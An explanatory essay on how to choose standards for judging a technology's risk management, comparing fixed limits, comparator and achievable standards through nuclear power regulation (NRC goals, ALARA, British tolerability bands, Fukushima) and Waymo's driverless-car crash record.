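# Setting achievable standards for judging how well a technology's risks are managed

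## Why one safety record can earn opposite verdicts

Two people can agree on every number in a safety record and still disagree about whether it deserves praise, because they hold it to different standards. A standard is the level of performance that counts as good enough. Managing a technology's risks means making its disasters rarer and less harmful, and to judge how well somebody does this, an outsider needs both a standard and an estimate of the risk that remains. The choice of standard became a subject of study in the 1960s, with the arrival of commercial nuclear power, and it also arises in heart surgery, spaceflight and artificial intelligence.

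Suppose a company runs a technology that has a 2% chance of disaster each year. Without safeguards, the chance would be 10%. Other companies in the same business have a 3% chance. Measures that engineers already understand and the company could afford would cut its chance to 0.5%. The government's limit, set to protect the public, is 0.1%.

The company's record is then five times better than no effort and a third better than its competitors' record. It is also four times worse than what the company could achieve, and twenty times over the public limit. All four comparisons are true, so the company's press officer and its fiercest critic could each write an accurate article about the record by using different ones.

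The verdict also depends on how difficult the risk is to manage. Suppose the company's plants stand on earthquake-prone ground while its competitors build on firm rock. Engineers estimate that an ordinary competitor would run at 4% on the company's sites, so the company's 2% looks twice as good. If the sites were instead unusually easy, and an ordinary competitor would run at 1% there, the same 2% would look twice as bad.

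| Kind of standard | The level that counts as good enough | Figure in the example | Verdict on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A risk that nobody may exceed, whatever the difficulty or cost | 0.1% | Twenty times too high |
| Difficulty-adjusted standard | What an ordinary operator would manage on an equally hard problem | 4% | Half the expected risk |
| Counterfactual standard | Better than what would have happened without the effort | 10% | Five times better |
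| Comparator standard | What someone else, or an existing technology, actually achieves | 3% | A third better |
| Achievable standard | What known means and reasonable effort can reach | 0.5% | Four times too high |

The difficulty-adjusted and counterfactual standards are easy to confuse because both give credit for facing a hard problem. The counterfactual standard compares the company with no effort at all, while the difficulty-adjusted standard compares it with an ordinary effort on the same problem. The counterfactual standard is much easier to beat, and it makes the company look better the more dangerous the technology is. If the untreated risk had been 50%, the company could claim to be twenty-five times better than no effort without having done anything more.

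A fixed limit has the opposite weakness. If the best known measures can only reduce the risk to 0.5%, no operator can meet a limit of 0.1% without shutting down or inventing better measures. Shutting down may well be the right answer. But a manager who expects to break the limit either way may conclude that cutting the risk from 2% to 0.5% gains nothing, since both count as violations. The public would then face four times the risk it needs to.

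### Outcomes and decisions

The example assumes that the yearly risk is known. In practice outsiders mostly see outcomes, which are weak evidence when disasters are rare. A company with a 2% yearly risk has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of getting through a decade without a disaster. At 0.5% a year the chance is about 95%. Even a company with no safeguards and a 10% yearly risk has about a one in three chance. A clean decade is only about 1.16 times as likely from the company that took every known measure as from the company that skipped them, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of either.

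Good managers can also be unlucky. About one in twenty companies with a 0.5% annual risk of disaster will have one within ten years, and investigators will then find it hard to believe that the managers chose well. Judging a decision means considering what the people who made it knew, what they could have found out with reasonable effort, and what other options they had. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the habit of judging a decision by its result instead. Results do become good evidence once there are enough of them. Over a thousand company-years, a 2% risk produces about twenty disasters and a 0.5% risk about five, a difference few people would miss. A heart surgeon might have enough results for such a comparison, but a nuclear operator will never have enough from its own plants.

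### How the question "how safe is safe enough?" arose

When electric utilities proposed building nuclear plants in the 1960s, the public asked whether the plants were safe. In *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, a paper for a seminar of the Venezuelan state oil company, Cornwell and Meyer (1997) recall that the industry had to work out what could go wrong, how often, and whether the benefits outweighed the risks. No established method existed for answering any of these questions.

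The best-known early attempt to work out what risks people accept was Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, supposed that society had arrived at acceptable balances between benefits and deaths "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If that is right, the accident statistics of long-established activities show what people accept without anyone having to ask them.

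According to Cornwell and Meyer, Starr calculated the deaths per person per hour of exposure for each activity, estimated the average yearly benefit per person, and compared the two. He separated voluntary risks, such as those of driving or rock climbing, from involuntary ones, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. He also used the death toll of conventional electricity, which he put at about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt power station, as a criterion for nuclear plants. In the table's terms, this is a comparator standard, with the added claim that society had already approved the comparator.

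The argument depends mostly on that added claim. People may put up with a risk because they have never heard of it, or because they have no way to escape it or to complain. Otway and Cohen (1975), commenting on Starr's work in *Revealed Preferences*, identified two ways to learn society's preferences about risk. One is to analyze recorded statistics, as Starr did, and the other is to survey people about their judgments.

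In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. They asked how risky each one was, how much benefit it brought and what level of risk would be acceptable. Participants generally thought current risks were too high. Their estimates of current risk also showed little systematic relation to their estimates of benefit, which casts some doubt on the idea that society has already traded one against the other. But the levels of risk they considered acceptable were higher for things that brought more benefit. This suggests that they were willing to make the kind of trade Starr described, even though they did not think the existing trades were good ones.

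This result supports only cautious conclusions. Seventy-six members of one organisation do not represent a country, and it is easy for respondents to call a risk too high when nobody mentions the cost of lowering it. Still, the study shows that people can live with a risk without finding it acceptable, and Starr's method assumes that they accept the risks they live with.

### Whether one limit could serve for everything

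Sixteen years later, Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, criticized the idea of an acceptable level of risk, though he acknowledged its advantages. Designers would have a clear target. Regulators could settle the ethical questions once, when they set the limit, and leave the rest to technical staff. Citizens could see how well the government was protecting them without understanding the engineering.

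In his view, nobody ever accepts a risk on its own. People choose among courses of action, each with its own risks and benefits. A driver who pulls out to pass a slow car accepts more risk to arrive sooner. The same driver may put off a trip home until well after the bars close, because waiting is easy and removes some danger. Both choices are sensible, but no single level of acceptable risk explains them both. If the acceptability of a risk depends on the benefits and the alternatives, then we cannot judge whether a technology is acceptable from a number that leaves them out.

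He gave the example of a rule that allows someone living at a plant's boundary for 70 years at most a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a particular emission. The rule treats two neighbours alike, though most people would say their situations differ. One is a middle-aged worker at the plant who chose the house because it was cheap and close to work. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the plant opened next door.

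The US Environmental Protection Agency had reached a similar view while preparing its response to a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. It surveyed the risks that society faces and the limits that various institutions had set. Fischhoff reports that it found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases and under all programmes. The agency listed other factors that might matter: how certain, severe and reversible the harm is, how familiar the risk is, whether people take it on voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them, and what the alternatives are.

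The limits that governments and companies have actually adopted bear this out. Cornwell and Meyer collected several for industrial sites, all of them stated as the yearly chance of death for a person at a given spot. Take an invented site where that chance is five in a million:

- Hong Kong's guidelines would accept it, since their limit was ten in a million.
- Western Australia would put it in a middle zone, where the figure alone settles nothing.
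- The Netherlands would refuse it to a new plant but not automatically to an existing one.
- The Venezuelan state oil company would ask only for reasonable reductions. Its upper limit, one in a thousand, was a thousand times looser than the Dutch limit for new plants.

So even people who all choose a fixed limit can reach opposite verdicts on the same site. The Dutch distinction between new and existing plants makes more sense on Fischhoff's account, because a company can still put a new plant somewhere else, while moving an existing one is far more expensive. If risk is all that counts, the distinction looks arbitrary, because a neighbour's death is just as bad at either plant.

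The argument against fixed limits is strong when one number applies to all technologies. In the invented example, a limit of 0.1% might be too strict for a plant that makes the only treatment for a fatal disease and too lax for a plant that makes slightly cheaper paint. The argument is much weaker when the limit applies to one technology and the people who set it have already weighed that technology's benefits and alternatives. Fischhoff complains that this weighing is usually hidden, so nobody can check it. He also noticed a practical motive for rigid limits, which has more to do with politics than with risk but isn't obviously a bad one. Some public interest advocates may favour rigid limits because they expect regulators to give too little weight to risks to the public, and the limits would help make up for that.

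Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is more demanding than asking whether total benefits exceed total costs, since a large total benefit can hide heavy losses for a few people, such as the neighbours of a landfill that takes in hazardous waste from a wide area. He saw that nobody could apply the test literally. Regulators cannot interview every citizen about every technology, and a citizen with a veto would have an incentive to hold out for more money. He suggested instead that panels of ordinary people, working rather like juries, set out which trade-offs a reasonable person would accept.

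The procedure begins by screening out people whose exposure is too small to need any compensating benefit, so it still relies on a numerical threshold, although Fischhoff wanted regulators to find out what people are willing to ignore rather than assume it. He also suggested that, after a technology passes, regulators might keep requiring any further safety measure that met an explicit test of cost-effectiveness, so the operator of an acceptable technology could still have to make it safer.

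### Safe, feasible and cost-justified precaution

American law has never settled on one answer either. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, distinguishes three levels of precaution, which normally run from strict to lenient.

Safe precaution means reducing a risk, regardless of cost, until no significant chance of devastating injury remains. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 applies this standard to pesticide residue on food, requiring "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" and an extra margin of safety for infants and children.

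Feasible precaution means reducing significant risks as far as possible without destroying the activity that creates them. The reduction must be technologically feasible, meaning that someone can achieve it, and economically feasible, meaning that the industry would survive it. This standard applies mainly to workplace safety, but the Clean Air Act similarly calls for the greatest reduction in hazardous emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency judges achievable, taking cost into account.

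Precaution is cost-justified up to the point where another dollar spent on safety prevents less than a dollar of harm. To find that point, an analyst has to put a price on lives, and Keating uses $5 million per life as an illustration.

Another invented example shows how much the three standards can differ. Suppose a disaster at the company would do $1 billion of damage, including a dollar value for lives lost. A first measure costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, which saves $10 million a year in expected damage. A second costs $25 million a year and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, which saves another $5 million a year. Cost-justified precaution requires only the first measure, which leaves the risk at 1%. Feasible precaution requires both, which lowers the risk to 0.5%, provided the business can spend $30 million a year and stay healthy. If 0.5% still counts as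 a significant risk, safe precaution requires the company to reduce it further or close.

Many economists and lawyers think that only the cost-justified answer is rational. They argue that the second measure spends $25 million to prevent $5 million of harm, and that the extra $20 million could have done more good elsewhere. Keating cites Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, two critics of the feasibility test, who argue that nobody has found a defensible theory to support it. He also reads a recent Supreme Court decision, *Michigan v. EPA*, as leaning toward cost-justification.

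Keating replies that the calculation treats society as one large person. Someone who skips an expensive precaution against a risk to themselves keeps the savings and bears the consequences. When a company skips it, the company and its customers keep the savings, while whoever lives nearby bears the injury. He adds that a serious injury takes away a person's basic ability to act, and few gains add nearly as much to that ability. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the people who would pay for a precaution are also the people it would protect. The cost-benefit argument is persuasive when they are, but Keating's objection is strong when they are different people, and it is close to Fischhoff's worry about the landfill. Fischhoff would not go as far as requiring the safe level, though, because a standard based on risk alone leaves out the benefits to the people it protects.

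The three levels also reveal a weakness in the idea of an achievable standard. Safe precaution works much like a fixed limit. Feasible and cost-justified precaution are both based on what known methods and reasonable effort can achieve, but they define "reasonable" differently. The company's achievable risk is 0.5% if reasonable effort means every precaution the business can bear, and 1% if it means every precaution that pays for itself. British regulators use their own version of the test, called reasonable practicability. Anyone who says a company has met an achievable standard should also say how much effort they counted as reasonable.

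### The tugboats without radios

A company might hope to avoid all this by arguing that 2% must be good enough if all its competitors run at 3%. An American appeals court dealt with this kind of defence in *The Tj Hooper* (1932), a ruling that lawyers still cite. A website of court opinions carries the full text under the name Go Syfert.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing strings of coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast the previous morning and a worse one that evening, but neither tug received them. The tugs' owner had supplied no radios, and the masters' private sets did not work. Only one towing line regularly equipped its tugs with receivers.

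Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges has little power to manoeuvre and so needs the warning more than most vessels. He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and the courts must ultimately say what the law requires. In the terms of the table, Hand refused to accept a comparator standard in place of an achievable one.

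Hand also did not infer from the sinking of the barges that the masters had chosen badly. Four other tows had put into the breakwater before anyone knew how the storm would turn out, and those of their masters who testified had all received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The master of the *Montrose* said he would have put in too if he had had the evening forecast. Hand found the tugs' navigation good enough after the gale began. The fault he found was in sending them out without a working receiver.

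Hand's famous sentence about a lagging trade went further than the case required. He observed that there was no custom about receivers, because some tugs had them and some did not, and that in such a case a court could simply say the more careful operators were right. This narrower point is useful for setting standards, because the most convincing evidence that a standard is achievable is often that an industry's best members already meet it, even if the average member does not.

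Later courts have mostly treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. Go Syfert lists citations of the ruling as recent as 2023. In 1998, a Vermont court cited the ruling alongside *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington State decision about eye doctors. Their standard practice did not include routine glaucoma tests for patients under 40, but the Washington court held that it could still find the doctors negligent.

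## Nuclear power: numerical limits and "as low as reasonably achievable"

Nuclear regulators combined a fixed limit with an achievable standard. An operator must keep people's radiation doses below the limit whatever the cost, and must then reduce them further as far as is reasonable. The limit matters most when safety is expensive. When safety is cheap, an operator can meet the limit easily, and only the second duty gives it a legal reason to reduce doses further.

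In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants and radioactive materials. It limits workers to 5 rem of radiation a year and members of the public to 0.1 rem. A rem is a unit of dose that accounts for how much harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. The average American receives 0.62 rem a year, about half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). Even when doses are below the NRC's limits, operators must keep trying to reduce them to a level "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

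The NRC uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. A common estimate under the model is that each rem adds about 0.05 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would have an added 1 in 400 chance of a fatal cancer, and a neighbour who received the full 0.1 rem would have an added 1 in 20,000 chance. Actual doses to neighbours are far lower. Reason puts the dose from living within a few miles of a plant at 0.0001 rem a year, which would add a 1 in 20 million chance.

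ALARA is only partly responsible for that gap. Operators have other reasons to keep doses down, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. But an operator could raise its neighbours' doses a thousandfold and still comply with the limit, so compliance alone is very little evidence of how well a plant protects them.

### The American safety goals of 1986

An operator can measure routine doses, but the risk of a meltdown must mostly be calculated. In 1986 the NRC published a policy statement on how low that risk should be. Under the policy, a plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways to generate electricity.

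The commissioners then defined "no significant risk" numerically. For someone living within about a mile of a plant, the chance of a prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the chance of dying in all other accidents. For people within about ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals came to 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer.

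The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had asked for 1% and thought the lower figure would be hard to reach. The commissioners based the limit on what neighbours could reasonably ignore rather than on what engineers could achieve. Fischhoff's objection to limits that leave out benefits applies here, although the comparison with other sources of electricity partly answers it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed applying similar numerical limits to AI.

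Nobody can check the cancer goal by counting deaths, because the extra deaths it allows are too few to detect. If a million people live within ten miles of a plant, about 2,000 of them die of cancer each year from other causes, and the goal allows the plant to add two. Calculating the risk is also hard, because an analyst has to estimate how often the reactor's fuel will overheat, whether the containment building will hold, where the wind will carry any release, and how fast people will leave.

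In 1990 the commissioners approved a substitute for these goals that requires only the first part of this calculation. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Dividing the goals by this limit shows that meeting it is enough if a core-damage accident would on average promptly kill fewer than 1 in 200 of the nearest neighbours and give a fatal cancer to fewer than 1 in 50 of the people within ten miles. Both conditions seem likely to hold for a plant with a sound containment. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in 1979, but little radiation escaped.

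The goals cover only deaths, which is a serious gap. The meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 drove about 150,000 people from their homes, but radiation caused no prompt deaths, so the accident would barely count against the prompt-death goal. The NRC notes that the goals do not cover the environment or the protection of workers. It also notes that the policy statement was never a regulation, though it influenced later decisions, including the analysis of whether to require changes at existing plants.

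### The British tolerability framework

Britain set its numbers after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government's safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that they should be based on public opinion. HSE published them in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. The framework has three bands of risk, each defined by a person's yearly chance of death.

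| Band | Workers | Public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 for a new nuclear station | Cut the risk or stop, whatever the cost |
| Tolerable | From there down to 1 in a million | From there down to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep it there; inspectors seldom ask for more |

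According to The Independent's *Parliament and Politics*, which gave the two upper figures for the public, HSE justified its choice by comparison with the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. The limit for workers came from the death rates of the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Someone who worked at that limit for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

HSE chose the word "tolerable" for a risk that people put up with for some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing. This avoids Starr's assumption that people accept whatever risks they live with. It also means that an operator in the middle band can't defend its record simply by showing that it is below the limit. HSE later used the nuclear framework as the model for its approach to all workplace risks. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* extends the three bands even to risks that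 nobody can quantify, though it is hard to see how an inspector would then decide where one band ends.

### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The middle band depends on a phrase whose meaning comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. *Reasonably Practicable*, a guide to safety cases from the Barbados Labour Department, describes how a Mr Edwards was walking along an underground roadway when part of it collapsed and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mine. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

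The law required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. As CASCAIDr's 2017 case note explains, the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". The test therefore favours safety, because the owner has to prove the case and is not excused if the money, time and trouble only slightly outweigh the risk.

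Suppose a safety measure would reduce the expected number of deaths over a plant's life by 0.1. If preventing one death is valued at £2 million, the measure is worth £200,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would require the operator to spend up to that amount. If costs are grossly disproportionate only when they exceed three times the benefit, the operator must spend up to £600,000. The measure would then be compulsory if it cost £500,000, even though it would fail the ordinary test, but not if it cost £700,000.

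The factor of three is only an illustration, because the court never gave a number. Evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry suggested about three for risks to workers and between two and ten for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. The choice of factor can decide a case. The invented company in the previous section could spend $25 million a year to prevent $5 million of expected harm, a ratio of five. It would have to spend the money under a factor of ten, cutting its risk from 1% to 0.5%, but not under a factor of three. In Keating's terms, the British test can fall anywhere between cost-justified and feasible precaution.

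This influential approach rests on little legal authority. HSE calls *Edwards* the key case and says the courts have offered little other guidance. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal prosecution, and came 25 years before the main modern statute.

Operators also supply most of the estimates that go into the calculation, and these can be badly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American watchdog group, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. Later recalculations cut that ratio to two, so the original had been too high by a factor of about 6.5. An error of that size in the British example could reduce the compulsory spending from £600,000 to about £92,000,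 even if the operator had documented its calculation.

### What the accident record can show

The safest way to check such calculations would be to compare them with experience. By late 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. If all of them had exactly met the American goal for core damage, we would expect about two core-damage accidents. The actual number depends on what one counts as a core-damage accident.

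| What the count includes | Number | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at exactly the American goal | 2.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) | 3 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Reactors with core damage in those accidents, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Those five reactors plus four partial meltdowns at early plants | 9 | 1 in 2,300 |

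The four early events occurred at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966), Lucens in Switzerland (1969), and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980). Lucens was a small experimental plant, so leaving it out is defensible. None of the counts includes military or research reactors.

The evidence that the world's reactors have missed the goal is weak, even though every count gives a rate worse than the goal. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 35% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for the accident rate runs from about 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400, or from about three times better than the goal to four times worse. Counting five reactors instead of three accidents doesn't add much information, since one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

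The world average is also the wrong figure for judging the NRC, because the NRC's goal covers American plants and no American power plant used Chernobyl's design. Excluding Fermi 1, the United States has had one core-damage accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and it happened before the goal existed. Operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each accident, so a rate averaged over 60 years may not describe any plant running today.

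Still, three accidents are enough to rule out extravagant claims of safety. If the typical reactor melted down once in a million years, the chance of seeing three or more accidents by now would be less than one in 500,000. But regulators can't use the accident record to distinguish a fleet that meets the goal from one that is twice as dangerous. To do that, they have to look at events more frequent than meltdowns, such as failures of backup equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists did this for a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric, and found it much less reliable in practice than was claimed in the risk assessments.

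### Fukushima and the belief that plants were already safe

In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission proposed a figure for core damage that matched the American one. Five years later an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In July 2012, after interviewing more than 1,100 people, the commission called the accident man-made. It found that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all electricity. The regulators had told operators that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, because it was improbable, and had then asked the operators to write up the reasons. Preparations for severe accidents were voluntary and covered human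 error and other causes inside the plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis.

The commission traced these failures to a belief that Japanese plants were already safe enough. The industry had avoided learning from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and resisting regulators had become normal practice. TEPCO opposed new safety rules because they would interfere with operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Concern about lawsuits can prolong complacency, because a company that has told a court its plant is safe will find it awkward to install a large improvement that opponents can treat as an admission that it was unsafe.

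Some allowance for outcome bias is fair, because an inquiry into a disaster will always find warnings that look obvious afterwards, but the commission relied on what officials knew and wrote before 2011. Like the tugs that carried radios, the Onagawa plant is also good evidence, without relying on hindsight, that a better standard was achievable. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and faced a tsunami of similar height, yet it shut down safely, largely because another company had built it on higher ground decades earlier.

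### Whether "reasonable" has a stopping point

Critics of ALARA say it fails in the opposite direction, because it sets no stopping point. If every dose carries some risk, there is always a lower dose to aim for. Epstein, in *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, argues that "reasonably" has come to cover any reduction that existing technology can deliver, with little regard for cost. He claims developers spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per plant on features such as excessive shielding. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, was milder in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), calling ALARA a fair idea that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures because people disagree about what is reasonable.

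The usual reply is that the rule already requires operators to consider cost. It defines ALARA as making every reasonable effort to keep doses low, taking into account the state of technology and the economics of improvements. When the NRC turned down petitions to abolish ALARA in 2021, it explained that operators comply by taking reasonable steps to track and reduce doses, and don't have to reach the lowest possible dose or use every possible method.

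In a 2022 revision, the NRC put the value of avoiding one person-rem of radiation at $5,200. One person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. A shield that spared ten workers 0.1 rem each every year for 20 years would avoid 20 person-rem, worth $104,000. The shield would be worth buying at $80,000 but not at $500,000. So the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable can have a stopping point even if no dose is perfectly safe, as long as people use the dollar value.

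In its 2026 proposal to change the rules, the NRC reported that operators vary widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that they generally spend well above the official value. This supports the critics' description of the practice, but it doesn't establish that inspectors forced the spending, since some operators may have had their own reasons.

The evidence on total cost gives the critics less support. The NRC expects its changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a power station. Epstein accepts the estimate and argues that the big savings would come from abandoning the linear no-threshold model and raising the limits themselves. The estimate may also be a poor guide to the cost of designing new plants, because the owners of existing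 ones have already paid for shielding. But a claim that ALARA is a major reason for the price of nuclear power needs better evidence than Epstein offers.

The health evidence can't settle the argument over very low doses. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, told Texas Public Radio that about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a tiny increase is extremely hard to find. According to Reason, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory argued in a July 2025 report for relaxing the public limit to 0.5 rem a year because studies had not found clear effects below 10 rem at low dose rates. Others see the same lack of clear effects as a reason for caution. A study too small to detect an effect can't show that the effect is zero, just as ten years without an accident can't show that a nuclear plant is safe.

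### What American regulators did in 2025 and 2026

In an executive order on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider replacing them with fixed radiation limits. The Energy Department had stopped using ALARA by July 2026, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026).

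The NRC proposed on 1 July 2026 to remove ALARA from its regulations. The proposal would keep the model for estimating risk and the main limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Below those limits, a "graded approach" to dose management would require more protective measures as doses rise. For example, workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need radiation training. Employers would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses as far as reasonably achievable. The public could comment until 31 August, and the rule may take effect in early 2027.

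Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the agency considered clarifying the word "reasonable" instead, but decided that the same disputes would probably continue. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule requiring drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because American states generally do require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions call for it, and courts have to decide what was reasonable.

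Nieh says the agency is not lowering the safety standard, because the limits stay the same. The main limits do, but the proposal allows exceptions. Some workers could exceed the annual limit if their total dose over several years stayed low enough, and the agency could vary the public limits case by case. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the dose limits for a plant's radioactive discharges.

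People disagree about whether doses will rise. Doug True, of the industry's trade association, told WTOP News that operators would keep looking for ways to lower doses. Current licensees wouldn't have to change their programmes, and Nieh expects little difference at existing plants. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Texas Public Radio that companies would lose an incentive to keep the practices that have protected workers and the public. Lyman's worry is more plausible for new companies than for existing ones, since new companies have no established programme to continue and the NRC expects the change to help them most.

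Measurements could resolve this disagreement within a few years, unlike a disagreement about the risk of a meltdown, because plants monitor their workers' doses. But the proposal would also introduce a reporting threshold for some of those measurements, which could make it harder for outsiders to see a gradual rise among the lower doses.

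## Self-driving cars: must they beat the average driver or a careful one?

The obvious standard for self-driving cars is a comparator standard, based on how often the drivers they might replace crash. Those drivers use the same streets, and car crashes are common, unlike nuclear meltdowns, which are too rare to show whether a plant meets its safety goal. To set the standard, someone still has to decide which drivers to count.

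Nearly all the useful evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

### How to compare a driverless taxi with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. American operators must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but they don't have to report their miles. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily.

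The human crash rate is easy to get wrong. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A self-driving taxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make the company look nearly twice as dangerous as it is, compared with human drivers.

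The human crash rate used for comparison must also come from similar streets. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways, count only passenger vehicles, and use crash records from the counties where the company operates. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a San Francisco service that expanded from its early test areas to the whole county. Its cars then spent more time on dense streets, where human drivers crash over 30% more often than the county average. Without the weighting, the company would have looked worse because its cars were driving on harder streets.

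NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police count of human drivers' crashes by 0.68, which raises the human crash rate by 47%. This correction helps Waymo, but without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

Minor collisions are harder to compare because few people would call the police about the slightest ones. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported with other vehicles or fixed objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death, and counts them regardless of who was at fault.

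The Waymo and human data still differ in some ways. Crashes are more common late at night, but the human mileage data are yearly averages, so nobody can match the two by time of day. Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to hurt. That probably explains only a small part of the drop in injury crashes, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much.

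### What the record shows

The table gives Waymo's results to June 2026. The human figures are the crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human rate.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Average drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
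| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The result in the last row is the most impressive but also the least certain. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report, so the count of three could rise.

Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. Their weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These make up almost half of the cars' injury crashes, and the number may be hard to reduce because a car has limited ways to avoid being hit from behind.

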